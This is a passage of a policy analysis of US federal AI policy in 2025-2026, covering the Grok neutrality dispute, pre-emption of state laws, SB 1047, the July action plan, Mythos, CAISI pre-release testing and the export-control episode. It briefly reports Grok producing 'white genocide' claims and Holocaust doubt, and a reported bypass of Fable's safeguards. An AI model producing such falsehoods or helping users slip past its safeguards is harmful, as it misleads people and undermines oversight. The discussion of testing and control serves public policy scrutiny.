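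Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking were "pretty harsh". Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the obvious test because it had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and expressed doubt about the Holocaust's death toll. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to OMB that Kratsios had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the order, and it repeated its call for action in a February 2026 letter. In March, Hickok found that the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people. Hickok's group had joined the campaign against Grok, but the order's supporters should find the inaction just as awkward, because a neutrality rule is hard to defend as neutral if it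 overlooks a model owned by a political ally of the president.

Some of these contracts also involve very little money. In September 2025, xAI agreed to provide Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, so withholding payment would be little threat. GSA's final clause caps a vendor's decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, which would be about 10 cents at that price. A vendor would care much more about losing access to the government and the prestige that comes with it.

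The government tried to shut out one major AI company, but on other grounds. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A district judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Neither court based its ruling on the Unbiased AI Principles.

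### The December 2025 order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, the day OMB published its guidance, Trump signed an order that Krishnan had worked on, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* covered the guidance and the push for a single national policy as parts of one story. Both involve the truthfulness of AI outputs. The December order criticizes state laws on the grounds that they force models to alter "truthful outputs", and cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example.

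The July plan had only told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. The new order went further. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most burdensome state laws and to make states that have them ineligible for the money left over from a $42 billion broadband programme once the networks are paid for. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.

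Both tools have legal weaknesses. The task force needs a judge to agree that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. One of its main arguments is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. The funding threat is weak because Congress approved the broadband money to build networks and attached no condition about AI. The threat can still work without a court victory if a state legislature decides that a new AI law is not worth the risk to its budget.

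### Would SB 1047 have made open models illegal?

Krishnan has claimed that SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made open models illegal. The bill's text does not support the claim as stated. A bill that did make open models illegal would be a strong argument for taking such decisions away from states.

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The largest well-known open-weight model at the time was Meta's Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies parameters by tokens by six, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. The bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 or any smaller open model.

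The bill also did not ban publishing the weights of a model above the threshold. The developer had to write a safety plan, test the model and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It also had to be able to shut down the model, but only the copies under its own control. An early version of the bill had worried open-source developers on this point, and its sponsors amended it.

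Krishnan has a better case about the most powerful open models of the future. The bill barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to take reasonable care over modified versions, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning them. Users can often strip the safeguards from an open-weight model cheaply, and the developer cannot recall it. Publishing an open model that could substantially help a novice build a biological weapon might well have been illegal. Legal uncertainty might also have discouraged companies from publishing safer models. This objection is reasonable, but it applies only to a small class of very large models, and the bill was meant to restrict the release of the most dangerous ones.

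### The "four Cs" and Congress

The December order also called for a proposal to Congress, and the White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. The framework addresses all of the concerns that Krishnan says a national law should meet, which he sums up as "four Cs": creators, communities, children and censorship. Sacks had used the same list to defend the order.

For creators, it supports protecting people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness, but leaves the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. For communities, it asks Congress to keep data centres from raising households' electricity bills. For children, it proposes age checks and tools for parents. On censorship, it would stop the government from coercing AI companies into changing content for partisan reasons.

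That last proposal is the best reply to Wheeler from Krishnan's side, because it would bind this administration as well as later ones. It also fits poorly with the "woke AI" order. A company that changes its model to keep a federal contract has not been coerced in the ordinary sense, but if officials used the neutrality rule to punish answers they disliked, the company would have a fair complaint under the administration's own proposal.

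In return, Congress would pre-empt state laws that place undue burdens on AI, and states could no longer regulate how companies develop models. States would keep general laws on fraud and child protection, control over where data centres go, and rules for their own use of AI. This is more generous to states than a simple ban on their AI laws, but it would probably end rules such as California's SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Whether the trade is a good one depends on what federal safety rules replace the state ones, and the framework opposes creating a new federal AI regulator.

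Congress had already resisted pre-empting state AI laws twice. In July 2025, three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December, supporters failed to get pre-emption into the annual defence bill, and Trump signed his order soon afterwards. The administration was still relying on voluntary agreements in late September 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Voluntary agreements don't need a vote in Congress, but they cannot pre-empt state laws.

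## Frontier risk: what the plan said, how it was judged and what 2026 tested

The administration has also relied mainly on voluntary agreements to manage frontier risk, the danger of severe harm from the most capable models through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The July 2025 plan covers this risk in about six of its 30 sections, which deal with understanding AI systems, testing them or coping when they fail.

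### What the plan recommends

In the plan, the White House concedes that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced an output, which makes such models hard to rely on where lives are at stake. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would therefore lead a programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits) and robustness (withstanding inputs that attackers design to make it fail). Agencies would also hold a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.

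CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would evaluate how much frontier models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would work "in partnership with frontier AI developers", so it would need their cooperation. The White House reasoned that because American models lead, adversaries will soon have any dangerous capabilities found in them. CAISI would also check foreign models for backdoors.

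On cyberattacks, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share intelligence about AI threats. Federal incident-response teams would add AI failures to their playbooks.

The plan comes closest to compulsion on biosecurity. It would require every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The government would enforce this instead of accepting a signed promise. Suppliers would also share data to identify malicious customers. But somebody spending private money could still order from a company that checks nothing. The rule would affect that person only if federally funded laboratories buy so much DNA that most suppliers decide to screen everyone.

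### What the plan leaves out

None of these recommendations imposes a duty on model developers, such as submitting a model to CAISI, publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident.

The plan also has no rule for what follows a bad test result. Suppose CAISI finds that a model due for release next month gives a biology student substantial help in making a pathogen. The plan does not set a limit on such help, name an official to judge whether the model exceeds it, or give anyone the power to delay the launch. CAISI can tell the company, which can then fix the model, postpone it or launch on schedule. If the company publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

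The White House would probably need a new law to impose a general duty on developers. But CAISI could have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities without one, and the plan does not ask it to.

The plan's other large omission is AI that surpasses people. AEI, a conservative think tank, liked much of the plan, but its paper *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* called it "conspicuously silent" on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The research on control is relevant to such systems, but the plan justifies it by the military's need for predictable tools.

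### How specialists judged it in 2025

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that the AI safety community generally applauded the plan and that many provisions pleasantly surprised people who worry about AI. Low expectations explain some of the applause. Trump's January order had called for "dominance", and Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, so people who had feared the government would abandon testing were relieved that the plan gave CAISI more work.

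Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and worries about people losing control of it, reviewed the proposals one by one in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He called the document "a far better plan than I expected" and was surprised that it had a section on interpretability. His most common objection was that provisions lacked the "teeth" to achieve their goals. He also complained that the introduction was all about a golden age, with no mention of a downside. This is slightly unfair, because the introduction ends with a call for "constant vigilance" against misuse and unforeseen risks. In a later online discussion, Mowshowitz accepted that he should have stressed how "terrible" he found the rhetoric and the administration's overall direction, but he did not withdraw his praise for the individual proposals.

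Others praised the same sections. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the testing for weapons risks and the work on interpretability. R Street, a free-market think tank, also approved of the testing in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, liked the plan's recognition that innovation depends on security. ARI, which campaigns for stronger guardrails, went further and described "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as the heart of the plan. That reading is generous, because the call is only one of 30 sections and specifies no funding amount.

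Several of these favourable readers wanted the plan to go further. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the stronger safety testing and noted that many recommendations matched its own submission to OSTP, but asked for strict export controls and for standards on what developers must disclose. Anthropic already published its own safety policies, so such a standard would have burdened it less than some of its rivals. IST, a security think tank, wanted an honest assessment of the risks of sharing increasingly powerful open models, which Chinese laboratories and military bodies can use as freely as anyone else.

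CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, came closest to filling the main gap. In November it recommended that OSTP and CAISI prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing "in case voluntary mechanisms prove inadequate". It also recommended adequate funding for CAISI and legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The proposal would have imposed nothing on developers immediately, but it would have given officials an emergency procedure, which they lacked when an emergency came seven months later.

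The most hostile response had less to do with frontier risk. A coalition of labour, consumer, environmental and other groups issued a rival "People's AI Action Plan", in which it accused the White House of letting technology and oil companies write the rules. The coalition objected to how AI's benefits and burdens would be shared, which better testing for biological weapons would not have addressed.

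### Krishnan's answer

Krishnan told Law Disrupted that the administration had always been aware of the risks. He said the plan had "a lot in there" about them and that officials had often discussed them in private. He objected to Biden's approach because he thought it "purely focused on existential risks". He argued that the best way to handle the dangers was "more technology, more innovation".

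The plan's text shows that the first part of this is right. The second is a good argument for cybersecurity, at least in the long run. A model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair its systems as well as help a criminal break in, and if defenders get good tools first, more capable models may leave everyone safer. The argument is much weaker for biology, because an attacker could release a pathogen long before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine. Even in cybersecurity, a small hospital needs time to install repairs. More technology also leaves open who gets a new model first and how long everyone else must wait, which became the main questions in 2026.

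### Mythos and the May agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Krishnan said the administration knew about it a week or two before the announcement but felt "caught by surprise". Anthropic had signed a testing agreement with the government in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Either the agreement did not give the government enough warning, or the warning did not reach senior officials.

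A Wall Street Journal report that Sarkari Forms reposted as *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes a call that month between Vance and the heads of the largest AI companies. Vance was alarmed that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and Treasury was among the agencies that wanted access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials also asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more companies. Sacks was calmer. He said on his podcast that "people are treating this like some existential threat," but he didn't think it was one as long as people used the tools to strengthen their defences.

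On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* credits Krishnan with helping to broker them. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*, citing Bloomberg, says only that he was part of a team that helped the companies agree. Either account is better evidence of his work on frontier risk than anything known about his part in drafting the plan.

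According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, because a model's refusals reveal little about what it could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and some of it can happen in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The Next Web mentions a 30-day review window, but NIST's announcement does not.

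These agreements extend the plan, which recommended testing in partnership with developers. NIST said it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the plan. The agreements also share the plan's main gap, since the announcement gives CAISI no power to stop a release.

By then journalists were describing a reversal. Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper after spending a year "systematically dismantling every meaningful AI safety effort" of Biden's. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* argued that officials had finally accepted concerns they used to dismiss. Axios's description of the first year is too strong, because CAISI kept testing models throughout it, but officials did change how they spoke. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that companies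 should release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it.

### The June order

The White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the order Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the shelved draft. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026). The signed order set the limit at 30 days, a change that mattered a lot to companies.

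Under Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up a voluntary system with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
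3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

The 30 days run before the release to partners. The public might therefore wait longer, depending on how much time the partners get.

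Much of the rest of the order builds on the plan. The order creates a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and distribute repairs, and it is meant to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The threshold and the 30-day period are new. The order is also narrower than the plan because its threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

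Krishnan told Law Disrupted that the order rules out a licensing regime for AI. The clause he had in mind only bars reading that section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. It does not stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law, and one agency did so ten days later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the public version with safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

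A warning that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed triggered the directive. Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the warning to executives at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and to reviewers at the NSA. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It says this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without the technique. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have known more than it told the company. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, withdrawing Fable did little to improve safety.

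The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it the power it had relied on in the letter. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, yet the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. A customer with staff in Canada sued. Dean Ball, who had drafted most of the plan, had already discussed on a Lawfare podcast the executive branch's lack of clear authority for mandatory vetting.

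Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos controls on 26 June. The same day another developer, evidently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June.

The directive went well beyond the plan. Axios described its controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime". The plan recommends export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, but it proposes nothing that would let the government withdraw an American company's model from the market. There is little sign that Krishnan was responsible for the directive. He had announced his departure six days before the letter, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles among the people now in charge.

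### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

Three days after the controls ended, the Financial Times published an interview in which Krishnan ruled out formal licensing. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he said, as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. He argued that a central agency would slow progress by making companies hire lawyers before every launch, and said it was "never, never going to happen under President Trump."

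When the host of Law Disrupted asked him later that month about the charge of a flip-flop, Krishnan disputed it. "Two things can be true at the exact same time," he said. He said the government could oppose red tape and still want to protect a power station from a dangerous model. He described the early look as lasting "maybe a few days" and applying to very few companies, and only to models with certain advanced capabilities, chiefly in hacking.

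This is a good answer for the May agreements and the June order. The plan had called for testing with developers from the start, and a short head start for defenders is compatible with light regulation of everything else. These steps look like a reversal more when compared with Vance's speech in Paris than when compared with the plan.

The answer does not work for the export controls. When the host asked whether the government might block a model, Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot" because the companies and the government got on so well. The government had in effect blocked two models the month before, and Anthropic had publicly objected. The absence of an FDA does not help his case much either. The FDA works under a statute, publishes its standards and has to explain a refusal, whereas the letter Anthropic received at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon gave no details of the security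 concern. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would involve some of the lawyers Krishnan wants to avoid, but it would also protect companies from sudden orders.

Critics of regulation had a similar worry. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, doubted that the review was voluntary and warned that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. This danger was easy to imagine because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its main products overnight may well agree to whatever officials suggest, even if compliance is nominally voluntary.

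Krishnan was even more wary of international oversight. He did not want to hand American AI to "a bunch of bureaucrats" abroad who did not have the country's interests at heart. But he praised a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US-led standards body, which Krishnan understood as industry self-regulation. According to the host, it would review new models for 30 days. Krishnan compared it to the film industry's ratings board, which Hollywood set up to keep the government from judging films. So he does not object in principle to checking models before release, provided that the industry does it. The comparison is not very reassuring, since a wrong film rating does little harm. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, is a better model, because it can fine and expel its members and a government agency supervises it.

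### The accord and the auditors

After Krishnan left, the administration moved some way towards self-regulation. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

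The accord is voluntary, like the plan, but goes further in content. The plan asked developers to cooperate with government testing but did not ask them to organise their own safety work in any particular way. Under the accord, the companies will choose their own auditors and must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start without an agreed list of what to check.
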